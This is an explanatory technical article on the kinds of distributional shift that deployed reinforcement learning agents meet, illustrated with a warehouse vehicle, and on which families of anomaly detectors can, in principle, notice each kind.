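# Types of anomaly met by deployed reinforcement learning agents, and which detectors can see them

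## Deployed agents and the five types of anomaly

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that maximize its reward. Researchers have applied it to many problems, including robotics and the control of nuclear fusion. An agent usually trains in one setting, often a simulation, and is then deployed in another, and the two seldom match for long. For example, a camera lens may collect dust, a floor may get wet, or the operators may change their priorities.

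An anomaly is a change, relative to training, in the process that generates the agent's experience. A change in the data alone is not enough. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of obstacles that move one cell at every step under a fixed rule. The agent's observations differ from step to step, but this is not an anomaly because the rule stays the same. If the obstacles start to move at random, or two cells at a time, the rule has changed and there is an anomaly. Anomaly detection, which many papers call out-of-distribution detection, is the task of noticing such a change from the data the agent produces while it works, preferably within a few steps.

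### How an agent works

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on the subject, reduce the arrangement to an agent, an environment and three signals that pass between them. At each time step the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and selects an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is always a single number, and finds itself in a new state. Then the cycle starts over. Written out, the record of an agent at work is one long string:

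S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

The probabilities p(s′, r | s, a) describe the environment. Each is the chance that state s′ and reward r come next after the agent takes action a in state s. The agent's policy, π(a | s), is the chance that it takes action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over the long run. In practice, the agent seldom receives the environment's full state. It receives an observation, which is whatever its sensors deliver.

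*Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an automated warehouse vehicle that has to reach a destination without hitting anything, and that meets hazards after training that its training never contained. *Towards Safety Assurance of Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Schmoeller Roza, Hadwiger and colleagues, 2023) later built such a vehicle in simulation. The agent observes an 84 by 84 pixel colour picture and the positions of the vehicle and its goal, a pallet. Its action sets a forward speed and a turning speed. The reward is +100 for reaching the pallet, −100 for hitting an obstacle and −10 for running out of time.

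A conventional path planner also proposes a route, and the vehicle loses 0.1 of reward for each step on which it departs from that route. If it swerves for 20 steps to avoid an obstacle and then arrives, its total reward is 100 − 20 × 0.1 = 98. If it stays on the route and hits the obstacle, the total is −100. Over many trips, these rewards push the policy towards swerving only when something is in the way.

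Sutton and Barto treat whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, including a robot's motors, its sensors and the computation of its reward. For the warehouse vehicle's policy, a scratched lens is therefore a change in the environment, just as a wet floor is.

### Why a frozen policy always answers

After training, engineers often freeze the policy, so its parameters no longer change. Researchers who test detectors do the same. For *OOD-RL-Bench*, a test bed for anomaly detectors, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained a policy for 210,000 steps to land a simulated spacecraft, then used that saved copy for every normal and disturbed flight. Freezing makes the record easier to interpret, because a policy that is still learning changes the record by visiting new places and trying new actions. Wibowo and colleagues do not count such differences as shifts. With a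 frozen policy, a lasting change has to come from the environment or from the hardware that runs the policy.

Freezing the policy does not make it cautious. Haider and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning systems return an action whatever the situation. The vehicle's policy is a neural network that computes two speeds from 84 × 84 × 3 = 21,168 pixel values and a few coordinates. An image from a mud-covered lens also has 21,168 pixel values, so the network performs the same calculation and returns two speeds. It has no output to indicate that an input is unfamiliar unless someone adds one.

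The speeds may be bad. Wibowo and colleagues cite a Robust Gymnasium benchmark result in which a policy for a simulated running robot earned a total reward of 5,751 with clean sensors and 901 when the experimenters added modest random noise to its observations. The robot kept moving throughout, but much less well.

An agent can also cause further anomalies by how it responds to the first. *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Illium et al., 2022) describes an agent that drives over a shelf because somebody has moved it. The products fall off, block the way and damage the agent, which now faces several things it never trained for. This escalation is the main practical argument for detecting anomalies early.

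### Five things that can go differently in a warehouse

Suppose the vehicle has a frozen policy and has worked without trouble for a month. Then its camera develops a fault and the pictures turn grainy. The fault doesn't move the shelves or the vehicle, but the same scene now produces a different observation. This is called observation corruption. Laboratory tests usually simulate it by adding independent random noise at each step, but Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* that real faults often look different. A smudge on a lens, for example, produces a long run of readings that are all wrong in the same way.

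Next, somebody spills oil near the loading bay. The camera works and the policy issues its usual braking command, but the vehicle slides half a metre further than before. This is a dynamics shift, because the same action in the same place now has a different outcome.

The warehouse manager then decides that chilled goods go out before everything else. Nothing the vehicle can photograph has changed, and the floor is dry. But a trip that serves the wrong order is now worth less, and the frozen policy keeps following the old priority. Reward changes pose an extra difficulty because the reward may not be available after deployment. Müller and colleagues note that computing it often takes human supervision or expensive monitoring, and they expect most real systems to run without it.

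A supplier replaces its wooden pallets with moulded plastic ones that did not appear in training. The new pallets are a novel entity. The workers, who used to stand aside when the vehicle approached, get used to it and begin to cross in front of it. This is an other-agent change, because the same people now follow a different policy.

Haider and colleagues list noisy sensors and workers as hazards, but not the oil, the new priority or the plastic pallet, though the same vehicle could encounter those too. Formal definitions need more care than these sketches, since a puddle of oil is also something new for the vehicle to observe.

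### Scores, thresholds and alarms

A detector is a function that takes some part of the agent's record and returns a score for each step. A higher score means stronger evidence that something has changed. In Mittag and colleagues' notation, the record of an episode is a sequence of entries (s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1}, d_t), where d_t marks whether the episode has ended, and the scores are z_0, z_1, and so on. The detector raises an alarm at step t if z_t ≥ h, where h is a threshold.

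A detector's inputs limit what it can notice. A second study, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), compared fifteen detectors, none of which reads the reward. When only the rewards changed, the detectors' scores stayed byte-for-byte identical.

A small example shows how researchers grade a detector. The vehicle drives five steps on dry floor and five on oil. The score for each step is the distance, in centimetres, between the position a learned model predicted one step earlier and the vehicle's actual position.

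| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | dry | dry | dry | dry | dry | oil | oil | oil | oil | oil |
| Score | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 9 |

A false alarm is an alarm on a normal step. With the threshold at 5, step 4 sets one off, so the false-alarm rate is one in five. Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of the anomaly and the first alarm. At this threshold it is zero, because step 6 reaches 5. Raising the threshold to 7 removes the false alarm but lengthens the delay to one step. At 10 the delay is three steps, and at 11 the detector never fires.

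AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random anomalous step scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The table contains 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of one oily and one dry step, and the oily step scores higher in every pair except step 6 against step 4. The AUROC is therefore 24/25 = 0.96, even if an engineer sets the threshold at 11 and the detector never raises an alarm.

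Something similar happened in OOD-RL-Bench. PEDM, a detector that predicts the next state with an ensemble of neural networks, had the best average AUROC of the eight detectors tested (0.874) but was the slowest to detect anomalies. Its average delay was 272 steps, and the maximum was 334, recorded when a detector never raised an alarm. Mittag and colleagues had set its threshold at the highest score it gave on held-out normal data, and many anomalous scores stayed below that until late in the flight. In their later study, they set thresholds so that 95% of normal scores fell below them, and PEDM's average delay was 12.5 steps. The simulated tasks and the mix of anomalies also differed, so the threshold probably explains much of the gap but may not explain all of it.

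With the looser threshold, nearly every detector in the study raises a false alarm on about 5% of normal steps. For a vehicle that makes ten decisions a second, that would be one false alarm every two seconds on average, which no warehouse would tolerate. Müller and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, in which people get used to ignoring a device that raises too many false alarms.

Averaging scores over time can remove false alarms, but it can also delay detection. If we replace each score in the table with the mean of itself and the score before it, the 6 at step 4 becomes a 4, and the false alarm at threshold 5 disappears. But the score at step 6 also falls to 4, which removes a correct alarm, so the first alarm comes one step late. Mittag and colleagues found the same trade-off on a larger scale. When they lengthened their detector's averaging window from 1 step to 20, its AUROC rose from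 0.929 to 0.969 and its delay rose from 2.2 steps to 6.2. Nasvytis and colleagues accumulate scores over the whole history, which statisticians call a sequential test. This suits anomalies such as a smudged lens, where no single reading looks very odd.

An AUROC also depends on which normal steps go into the comparison. Many scores rise during an episode even when nothing is wrong, perhaps because the end of a trip is harder to predict than the middle. If the anomaly always starts a third of the way in, a detector can look good just by telling late steps from early ones. Mittag and colleagues found this in OOD-RL-Bench with a detector that measures how fast nearby trajectories drift apart. Its AUROC was 0.901 when they compared late disturbed steps with earlier undisturbed ones, but 0.539, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, when they compared the disturbed steps with the same time steps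 in a matching undisturbed flight. AUROCs from studies without such a control deserve some suspicion.

### Change, harm and cause

An anomaly need not do any damage. The vehicle may steer round a plastic pallet as well as it does a wooden one, and a new floor coating with better grip is a harmless dynamics shift. Müller and colleagues call it a common misconception that all anomalies are dangerous; whether one is depends on what safety means for the agent. They also give the example of a self-driving car whose only goal is to get from one place to another on the highway, and which might ignore signs of a forest fire beside the road. Although the fire has not affected the car's driving, a human operator would still want to know about it. They leave open where to draw the line between small changes that a detector should ignore and changes it should report.

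Identifying the cause of a change is a separate and harder task than detecting it. Suppose the vehicle ends a step 7 centimetres from where the model predicted. The cause could be oil on the floor, a position sensor that reads 7 centimetres off, or a worker who shoved the vehicle. The score is the same in each case, but the first requires cleaning the floor, the second a technician, and the third a conversation with the worker. Wibowo and colleagues describe tracing observed data back to the changed component as an open research problem.

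They also show that a change can be undetectable from observations alone. For example, suppose an agent starts on the left side of a room 70% of the time, and its camera shows the true side. Later, it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but a camera fault mirrors the image, so it still observes "left" 70% of the time. Both the starting positions and the camera have changed, but a detector that only counts starting observations can't detect either change. The fault becomes visible only when the agent moves and the image shifts in the wrong direction.

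## Defining each type by the part of the process that changed

To identify which part of the process has changed, Wibowo and colleagues first list its parts by splitting a single step of the agent's work into the mechanisms that generate it.

### One step in five factors

Five quantities make up a step: the true state s, the observation o, the action a, the next state s′ and the reward r. The chain rule of probability turns the chance of any particular combination into a product, with the quantities in the order in which they arise:

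p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, o, a) p(r | s, o, a, s′)

This holds for any five quantities whatever. Two assumptions about agents make it simpler. Where the warehouse vehicle ends up depends on where it was and what it did, and the picture its camera delivered makes no further difference, so o drops out of the fourth term. The reward depends on the real trip and not on the picture, so o drops out of the last term too. That leaves

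p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′)

The factor p(s) gives the probability of each starting state, meaning where the vehicle stands and how the warehouse looks when a trip begins. It is a separate factor only then, because every later state is the s′ of the previous step. Sensing is p(o | s), the probability of each picture given the true scene. The choice of action is p(a | s, o), though a policy that receives only the picture depends on o alone. The physics is p(s′ | s, a), and the scoring rule is p(r | s, a, s′).

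Wibowo and colleagues call an anomaly a distributional shift, meaning that the product of the factors differs before and after the shift for the same policy parameters. At least one factor must therefore have changed. Three of the warehouse mishaps correspond to one factor each. Observation corruption is a change in p(o | s), a dynamics shift is a change in p(s′ | s, a), and a reward change is a change in p(r | s, a, s′).

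The scheme also covers two changes that the warehouse story left out. Trips might begin from a new charging station, which alters p(s). Or engineers might keep the trained parameters but run them at lower numerical precision or on another chip, so the same picture yields slightly different speeds. This alters p(a | s, o), and Wibowo and colleagues call it a change in policy implementation.

The test environment for all five types is a 30 by 30 grid in which an agent has to reach a goal past ten obstacles, with one mechanism changed at a time.

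| Factor | What it covers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(s) at the start | initial states | agent starts on the bottom side | agent starts on the right side |
| p(o \| s) | observation | view centred on the agent | same view, displaced by one cell along both axes |
| p(a \| s, o) | policy implementation | agent compares exact action scores | agent compares rounded scores |
| p(s′ \| s, a) | dynamics | obstacles stand still | obstacles move one cell per step |
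| p(r \| s, a, s′) | reward | −0.0001 per move, −10 per obstacle, +10 at the goal | −0.1, −1 and +1 |

The change in the reward row is not just a rescaling, because it reduces the number of extra moves worth making to avoid one collision from up to 100,000 to ten.

The factors also differ in how they affect the best policy. *AdaRL* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) had already given changes in observation, dynamics and reward separate parameters. It showed that if only the observation function changes, the best policy, written as a function of the true state, stays the same. A grainy camera makes it harder for the vehicle to tell where it is, but doesn't change its best route. On an oily floor, even a vehicle with perfect sight has to brake earlier than it learned to.

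### Borderline cases

Which factor a fault belongs to can depend on where the engineer measures the action. Suppose the policy commands one metre per second but an actuator fault, such as a worn motor, means the robot moves at only 0.8. If a is the command, the dynamics have changed, because the same command in the same state now leads to a different next state. If a is the delivered speed, the dynamics are the same and p(a | s, o) has changed. Wibowo and colleagues treat a as the command when they classify random noise added to a simulated robot's actions as a change in dynamics. They also list "hardware execution" under policy implementation, which fits a chip that computes the wrong command better than a motor that fails to carry out the command it receives.

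Scenery also has to be assigned to factors by convention. Wibowo and colleagues assign colours and layout that stay fixed during an episode to the initial state, lights that move during it to the dynamics, and the camera's position to the observation mechanism. A tinted lens and a repainted wall might therefore produce nearly the same pixels but belong to different factors. One event can also change two factors. When experimenters swap one robot arm for another, the dynamics change because the same command moves the new arm differently, and the initial state changes because the arm in the camera image has a different shape.

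A change counts only if it affects situations that occur. Oil in an aisle that the vehicle never enters doesn't change the record of its work. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) calls this case dormancy: if the deployed policy never reaches the states and actions that the change affects, the old and new dynamics agree on everything it meets. The oil becomes a shift once something else, such as a new charging station, sends the vehicle down that aisle. Changes that do count can't cancel each other in the full product. For example, a camera fault may restore how often the vehicle observes "left", but it doesn't affect how often the vehicle is actually on the left.

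### Other agents hide inside the dynamics

No separate factor represents the workers who began to cross in front of the vehicle, or anyone else on the floor. They are part of the vehicle's environment, so one of the five factors must already include their behaviour.

Suppose the vehicle shares a crossing with a forklift. Let b be the forklift's action and q(b | s) the chance that its driver chooses b in state s, which is to say the driver's policy. What physically happens depends on both actions, through P(s′ | s, a, b). If the vehicle's record leaves b out, it contains only an average over the things the driver might do, weighted by how often the driver does them:

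P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b q(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

*Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula for any number of other agents. Because q appears on the right-hand side, a new q generally changes the vehicle's transition probabilities, even if the physics stays the same.

Take some made-up numbers. The vehicle's action is to drive on. If the forklift yields, the vehicle always gets across. If the forklift doesn't yield, the vehicle gets across 20% of the time and otherwise has to stop. With a driver who yields with probability 0.9,

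P(across | s, drive on) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92

Then a new driver takes over, who yields with probability 0.3:

P(across | s, drive on) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44

The vehicle now succeeds at the crossing half as often, although the floor, tyres and brakes are unchanged. *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity* (2026) sets up all its environments this way, varying a parameter that governs how the other agent decides while keeping the physical dynamics fixed.

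Oil on the floor could produce the same crossing rate of 0.44. Suppose the old driver still yields nine times in ten, but the slippery floor cuts the vehicle's chance of crossing to 0.48 when the forklift yields and 0.08 when it doesn't. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 0.48 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.44. That figure alone can't distinguish the oil from the new driver, but a log of the forklift's moves would. When the forklift yields, the vehicle still crosses every time with the new driver, but less than half the time with the oil.

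The reward factor can change as well. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that when other agents change their policies, an agent's perceived rewards change along with its perceived transitions. Suppose the manager deducts 10 points whenever the vehicle crosses in front of a forklift that has not yielded, and the recorded next state shows only that the vehicle got across. With the old driver, such crossings were 0.02 out of 0.92, or about 2% of the successful ones. With the new driver, they are 0.14 out of 0.44, or about 32%. The average deduction for the same state, action and next state therefore rises from 0.2 points to 3.2, although the rule has not changed. This effect may be why Haider and colleagues, who sorted their warehouse hazards by the elements of the standard formal model, assigned workers and other robots to two elements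 each and noisy sensors to only one.

Randomness in another agent's behavior is not an anomaly by itself. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) explains that if the other agents follow a fixed policy, even a random one, the agent faces an ordinary stable environment. For example, a warehouse driver who has yielded nine times in ten for years is part of that stable environment. An anomaly begins when the driver's probability of yielding changes.

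Even then, the type of change depends on how the process is described. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) treats the other agents' policies as a hidden variable of the state. If training mixed careful and careless drivers at random, one per trip, then a careless driver in deployment is an ordinary draw from the training mixture. If careless drivers become more common, the mixture changes, which under this description is a change in the distribution of initial states. Wibowo and colleagues accept that the type depends on whether one describes the interaction from a single agent's side or for all agents jointly.

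The agent may also have caused the change. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) uses the term "endogenous non-stationarity" for cases in which others adapt to a policy after its deployment. One example is the workers who got used to the vehicle and stopped standing aside. People can adapt this way even if the policy is frozen, and a simulator with scripted workers would not have produced their response.

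### Novel entities: new values and new variables

The plastic pallets don't correspond to any factor either, for a more basic reason. The definition compares two distributions over the same variables, and those variables may not be able to describe a new object.

Suppose the engineers describe the warehouse by the position and weight of every pallet. Wooden pallets weigh 25 kilograms and the plastic ones weigh 10, which is a new value of a variable already in the description. If the plastic pallets are there when a trip begins, p(s) now assigns some probability to a value that used to have none, so the change is in the initial states. The law that connects weight to motion already held for 10 kilograms, but the policy had not been trained at that weight. If a lorry brings the pallets in halfway through a trip, they enter through the dynamics instead.

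*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) includes an experiment with a pure case of new values. One agent signals the colour of a goal, and another moves to the landmark of that colour. Partway through training, the red, green and blue landmarks become cyan, magenta and yellow. Colour was already part of the description, so only its values are new.

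Now suppose the plastic pallets have wheels and a brake. The description has no place for a brake, so two scenes that look identical in it can behave differently. Say a wooden pallet stays put 95% of the time when the vehicle nudges it. A wheeled one stays put 95% of the time with the brake on and 5% with it off, and workers leave the brake on for 60% of the pallets. Without the brake in the description, the chance that a nudged pallet stays put is

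0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59

Repeating the forklift calculation with the hidden brake in place of the hidden driver again gives what looks like a dynamics shift, from 0.95 to 0.59. In a comparable case, where a real pendulum carries an extra weight that its simulator does not model, Wibowo and colleagues attribute the difference to dynamics.

The brake also makes the past useful for predicting what comes next, even when the described state is the same. Brakes stay as people leave them, so a pallet that rolled at the first nudge will probably roll at the second. This breaks the assumption behind the simple product of five factors, that s and a are enough to predict s′. Engineers can restore that assumption by adding the brake to the description and writing "none" for every wooden pallet, but then the wheeled pallet is a new value of a known variable. An object can bring a new variable only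 if s leaves out part of the state of the world, so whether it brings a new value or a new variable depends on the list the engineers started from as much as on the object.

Innes (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, points out that nearly all planning methods assume the relevant variables and actions are known before learning begins, and develops a method for agents that start out unaware of some. *RAPid-Learn* (2022) defines novelty as new entities together with states, operators (possible actions) and predicates (properties) that the agent did not know. It also requires that the novelty make the agent's plan fail. This requirement is too narrow for anomalies in general, since some are harmless.

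Novelty also depends on the agent's senses. *NovelGym* (2024), a test environment for agents in open worlds, gives the example of a flipped floor plan, which is new to an agent that relies on a fixed layout but perhaps not to one that steers by lidar, a laser rangefinder. Whether a detector can see an object absent from training therefore depends partly on which of the object's properties the agent's record can represent.

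### What changed, when, and what shows

Oil on the loading bay changes the same factor, p(s′ | s, a), whether it has been there since the vehicle's first day or somebody spilled it later. Wibowo and colleagues therefore specify a shift by what changed and, separately, by when.

They distinguish three regimes, based on when the change occurs. In the out-of-distribution regime, conditions in deployment differ from those in training. In the non-stationary regime, conditions change while the agent is operating. The combined regime involves both. On this account, "out-of-distribution" and "non-stationary" describe only when a change occurs, though much of the literature uses them as if they were kinds of change. Last Tuesday's spill, after a month that matched the training simulator, looks like a combined case, because the floor now differs from both the simulator's floor and last week's.

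The timing of the change affects which data can serve as a reference. After a spill in mid-operation, new data can be compared with the vehicle's own log from before the spill. If the real floor was always more slippery than the simulated one, the warehouse log has no data from before the change, and only the training data can serve as a reference.

Wibowo and colleagues treat the routes taken, the states visited, the total reward and the success rate as consequences of a shift, not as places where one can originate. This makes sense because the same shift had different effects on two learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, in their grid experiment. They introduced each change after episode 250 of 400 and let the agents go on learning. The displaced view cut DQN's average success rate from 0.96 over the 50 episodes before the change to 0.44 over the 150 after it. PPO's rate rose slightly, from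 0.73 to 0.76, because it was still improving, so anyone who watched only PPO's average would have found no sign of the change.

Wibowo and colleagues use a fall in average performance to estimate when a shift happened, but they warn that such a fall neither establishes that a shift occurred nor identifies which component changed. A run of unusually crowded days, for example, could lower the vehicle's success rate even if no component had changed.

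### Unusual states under unchanged rules

States that the agent seldom or never visited in training are perhaps the easiest consequence to mistake for a cause. Let d_t(s) be the chance that the vehicle is in state s at step t of a trip. The starting arrangement fixes d_0, and each later step follows from the one before:

d_{t+1}(s′) = Σ_{s,o,a} d_t(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a)

Four of the five factors appear here, counting p(s), which enters through d_0. The reward does not appear because a frozen policy does not respond to it. A change in any of the four can lead the vehicle into unusual states. If "unusual states" were a separate type of anomaly, an engineer would count the same puddle of oil twice, once for the slippery floor and again for the vehicle that slid into the wrong bay.

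The vehicle can also reach unfamiliar places when no factor has changed. Suppose traffic forces it through a narrow back aisle on one trip in 200, and training consisted of 300 trips. The chance that training never included the back aisle is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%. If training missed the aisle, the vehicle will go through it about five times in its first thousand working trips, and each visit will look new compared with the training data.

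*Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) notes that if the environment and the policy are both deterministic, an agent that starts reaching new states under an unchanged policy has probably met changed dynamics. For example, if nothing about a vehicle's trip were random, and it had the same starting point and sound sensors, it would repeat the trip exactly, so a single departure would be enough to show a change. With randomness, a new state is only a hint, and one has to compare how often states occur.

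The same reasoning applies to a policy that learned from a fixed log of other drivers' trips and then prefers aisles those drivers avoided. Wibowo and colleagues do not count this gap in coverage as a shift, because nothing in the warehouse has changed. This is consistent, but the policy may be as badly prepared for an aisle missing from its data as for a floor covered in oil. An alarm in that aisle is false by their definition, though it might still be useful to the warehouse manager.

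## What each family of detectors can see in principle

Detectors have access only to the record the five factors generate, not to the factors themselves. They usually read only part of that record, such as the camera images, or the images and the commands. Detectors fall into families according to the part they read.

| Family | Reads | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| State | the current observation o_t | a reading far from the training data, or rare in it |
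| Temporal-feature | the last L observations | a window with an unusual slope, spread or rhythm |
| Transition | o_t, the action a_t and the next observation o_{t+1} | an outcome that differs from a learned prediction |
| Disagreement | o_t and a_t | predictions that differ from one model to another |
| Policy uncertainty | o_t, through the policy's own network | no action clearly ahead of the others |
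| Occupancy | o_t and a_t | an unusual pairing of situation and action |
| Reward monitor | rewards, sometimes with the steps that earned them | rewards unlike those of a reference period |
| Other-agent model | o_t and another agent's move b_t | a move to which the model gave a low probability |

### How the scores work

A state detector judges each observation by itself. The simplest version, the Mahalanobis distance, stores the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the training observations and scores a new observation x as (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ). Suppose the warehouse vehicle reports its speed and motor current in standard deviations from their means, and the two normally have a correlation of 0.9. When both are one standard deviation high, the score is 1.05. When speed is one standard deviation high and current is one low, the score is 20, although neither reading is unusual on its own. Other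 state detectors estimate how dense the training data is around the observation. Still others train a network called an autoencoder to compress and rebuild normal observations, then score how badly it rebuilds the new one. Mittag and colleagues caution that an autoencoder sometimes rebuilds unfamiliar inputs well too.

Temporal-feature detectors summarize a window of recent observations. DEXTER, which Nasvytis and colleagues proposed, extracts statistics from the window and passes them to isolation forests, which score a point by how easily random cuts separate it from the rest. The window length is fixed in advance, so a pattern much slower than the window looks almost constant. DEXTER also gives each channel of the observation its own forest, so it would not detect that speed and current had stopped moving together if each kept its usual pattern over time.

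A transition detector learns from normal operation to predict the next observation, then scores the gap between the prediction and what happened. PEDM trains several such models, draws candidate outcomes from each, and scores the distance from the actual observation to the nearest candidate. A disagreement detector also trains several models but scores only how far apart their predictions are. The occupancy detector in Mittag and colleagues' later study joins observation and action into one vector and takes its Mahalanobis distance from normal operation. Like all occupancy detectors, it makes no prediction.

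High entropy (a measure of spread) in a policy's action probabilities can signal an anomaly. With three possible actions, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39, against a maximum of 1.10 when all three are equally likely. But entropy can also be high for an innocent reason, such as a junction from which two routes are equally short. Neural networks can also be very confident about anomalous inputs, so low entropy doesn't guarantee a familiar one. Unless the policy has a memory, its entropy depends only on the current observation, so it can't carry more information about a change than that observation does.

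A detector gains little from reading actions as well as observations if the policy is frozen and always gives the same action for the same observation, because a window of observations then determines the actions. This may be why Mittag and colleagues lost only 0.010 of AUROC when they removed actions from one of their transition detectors. Reading actions helps more when they don't match the logged observations, as happens with delayed sensors.

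A sequential test adds up another detector's scores instead of using the record directly. Those scores could be state readings, rewards or prediction errors.

### The limit on every detector

Let z be everything a detector has read when it decides whether to raise an alarm. It could be one picture or a month of rewards. Let P₀ be the distribution of z in normal operation and P₁ its distribution during the anomaly. The total variation distance between them, TV(P₁, P₀), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₁ and P₀ assign to any single event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If A is the set of records that set off the alarm, then

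P₁(A) = P₀(A) + [P₁(A) − P₀(A)]

P₁(A) ≤ P₀(A) + TV(P₁, P₀)

The second line follows because A is one of the events over which the total variation distance takes its maximum. The alarm rate under the anomaly, P₁(A), can therefore exceed the false-alarm rate, P₀(A), by at most that distance. The inequality holds for every A, so more training data or a better score, which change only A, can't raise this limit. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) applies this standard result to the checks that AI agents write into their own programs.

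In the forklift crossing example, the vehicle had to stop at 8% of crossings with the old driver and 56% with the new one. For a detector that reads only whether the vehicle got across, the distance between the two drivers is 0.56 − 0.08 = 0.48. If it raises an alarm at every stop, its false-alarm rate is 8% and its alarm rate is 56%, the most that the bound allows. A detector that reads the forklift's own moves can do better, because the old driver refused to yield 10% of the time and the new one refuses 70% of the time, which gives a distance of 0.60.

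Oil on the floor produced the same 56% stop rate as the new driver. The forklift's moves don't change, so the distance is zero for a model of the driver, which will raise alarms only at its usual false-alarm rate. A detector that reads both the forklift's move and the outcome can see when the forklift yields and the vehicle still fails to cross. This never happened on the dry floor, but with oil it happens at 0.9 × 0.52 = 47% of crossings.

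The bound also caps AUROC. If the distance is D, a detector with false-alarm rate f has an alarm rate on anomalous data of at most f + D, or 1 if that is smaller. The area under that line is 1 − (1 − D)²/2, so AUROC is at most 0.86 when D = 0.48, 0.68 when D = 0.2, and 0.5 when D = 0.

Real detectors usually fall short of these ceilings, because reaching one requires knowing P₁, meaning exactly what the anomaly will look like, and nobody knows that beforehand. A positive distance only means that some detector reading the same data could do better than chance. The choice of data can still matter a great deal in practice. In one of Cao and colleagues' experiments, on the arcade game Seaquest, checking 32 randomly chosen relations between recorded variables cut the share of missed failures from about half to under 4%.

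### Reward changes

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the probability of a whole trajectory τ under a policy π as

p(τ) = ρ₀(s₀) Π_t π(a_t | s_t) p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

where ρ₀ is the distribution of starting states. No reward term appears. When the warehouse manager puts chilled goods first, every factor on the right stays the same, and so does the distribution of every sequence of states and actions. The same holds with a camera in between, because the observation factor has no reward in it either. The total variation distance is therefore exactly zero for any detector that reads observations and actions, over one step or a million. This explains why changing only the rewards left the scores of Mittag and colleagues' fifteen detectors identical.

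The argument requires a frozen policy that doesn't take rewards as an input. RL², which Wibowo and colleagues cite, is an exception. Its network parameters stay fixed, but its behaviour adapts to the history of interaction, including past rewards. Its actions could therefore shift after a reward change, and a detector might detect the shift. The same is true of an agent that keeps learning. People may also move around the warehouse differently in response to a new priority, but then their behaviour has changed as well as the reward.

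A reward monitor can detect a change in the reward rule, but the simplest kind, which tracks only the average reward, can confuse a new rule with a bad day. Suppose the vehicle earns 100 for a successful trip, minus 0.1 for each step off its route, and swerves for 20 steps on one trip in ten. Its average reward for a successful trip is then 100 − 0.1 × 20 × 0.1 = 99.8. On a crowded day it swerves on half its trips, and the average falls to 99.0. If the manager instead raises the penalty to 0.5 on a quiet day, the average is 100 − 0.5 × 20 × 0.1, which is also 99.0. A monitor that predicts the reward for each step can tell the two apart, because each step off the route still loses the predicted 0.1 on the crowded day, but loses 0.4 more than predicted after the manager's change.

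Cao and colleagues use a cruder monitor, the outcome rule, which raises an alarm when the number of successes in an episode falls below half its normal average. In a game where a program normally rescues 1.9 divers per episode, it raises an alarm only when an episode has no rescues. The rule could not detect a change in what each rescue is worth. It also needs successes that the program can observe, and one of their five test domains had none.

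### Cameras that mirror, delay or shift

Wibowo and colleagues' mirrored camera shows how a change can escape a detector that reads only observations. The share of episodes that start on the left falls from 70% to 30%, but the camera now mirrors the image, so the 70% that start on the right appear as "left". The first observation is therefore "left" as often as before, and the distance between its distributions before and after the change is zero. If a second sensor also reported the true side, the distance would be 1, because the true side always matched the camera's observation before the change and never matches it afterward.

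A transition detector can notice the mirroring when the vehicle moves sideways. If the vehicle is 3 metres to the right of the room's centre, the mirrored image puts it 3 metres to the left. When it drives 1 metre to the right, the detector predicts a position 2 metres to the left of the centre, but the image shows 4. If the vehicle drives straight ahead, the image matches the prediction. If a wiring fault had also reversed the steering, the image would shift as predicted during sideways movement too. In a room with left-right symmetry, the record would then always match normal operation, so no detector reading only that record could notice the faults.

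A delayed camera is harder to detect than a mirrored one. Suppose the vehicle makes ten decisions a second, drives at 1 metre per second and starts to receive each position reading five steps late. Every reading is a position the vehicle held half a second ago, so a state detector finds nothing unusual. The reading jumps back 40 centimetres when the delay begins, then advances 10 centimetres a step as before. A temporal-feature detector that missed the jump would find only normal windows after it.

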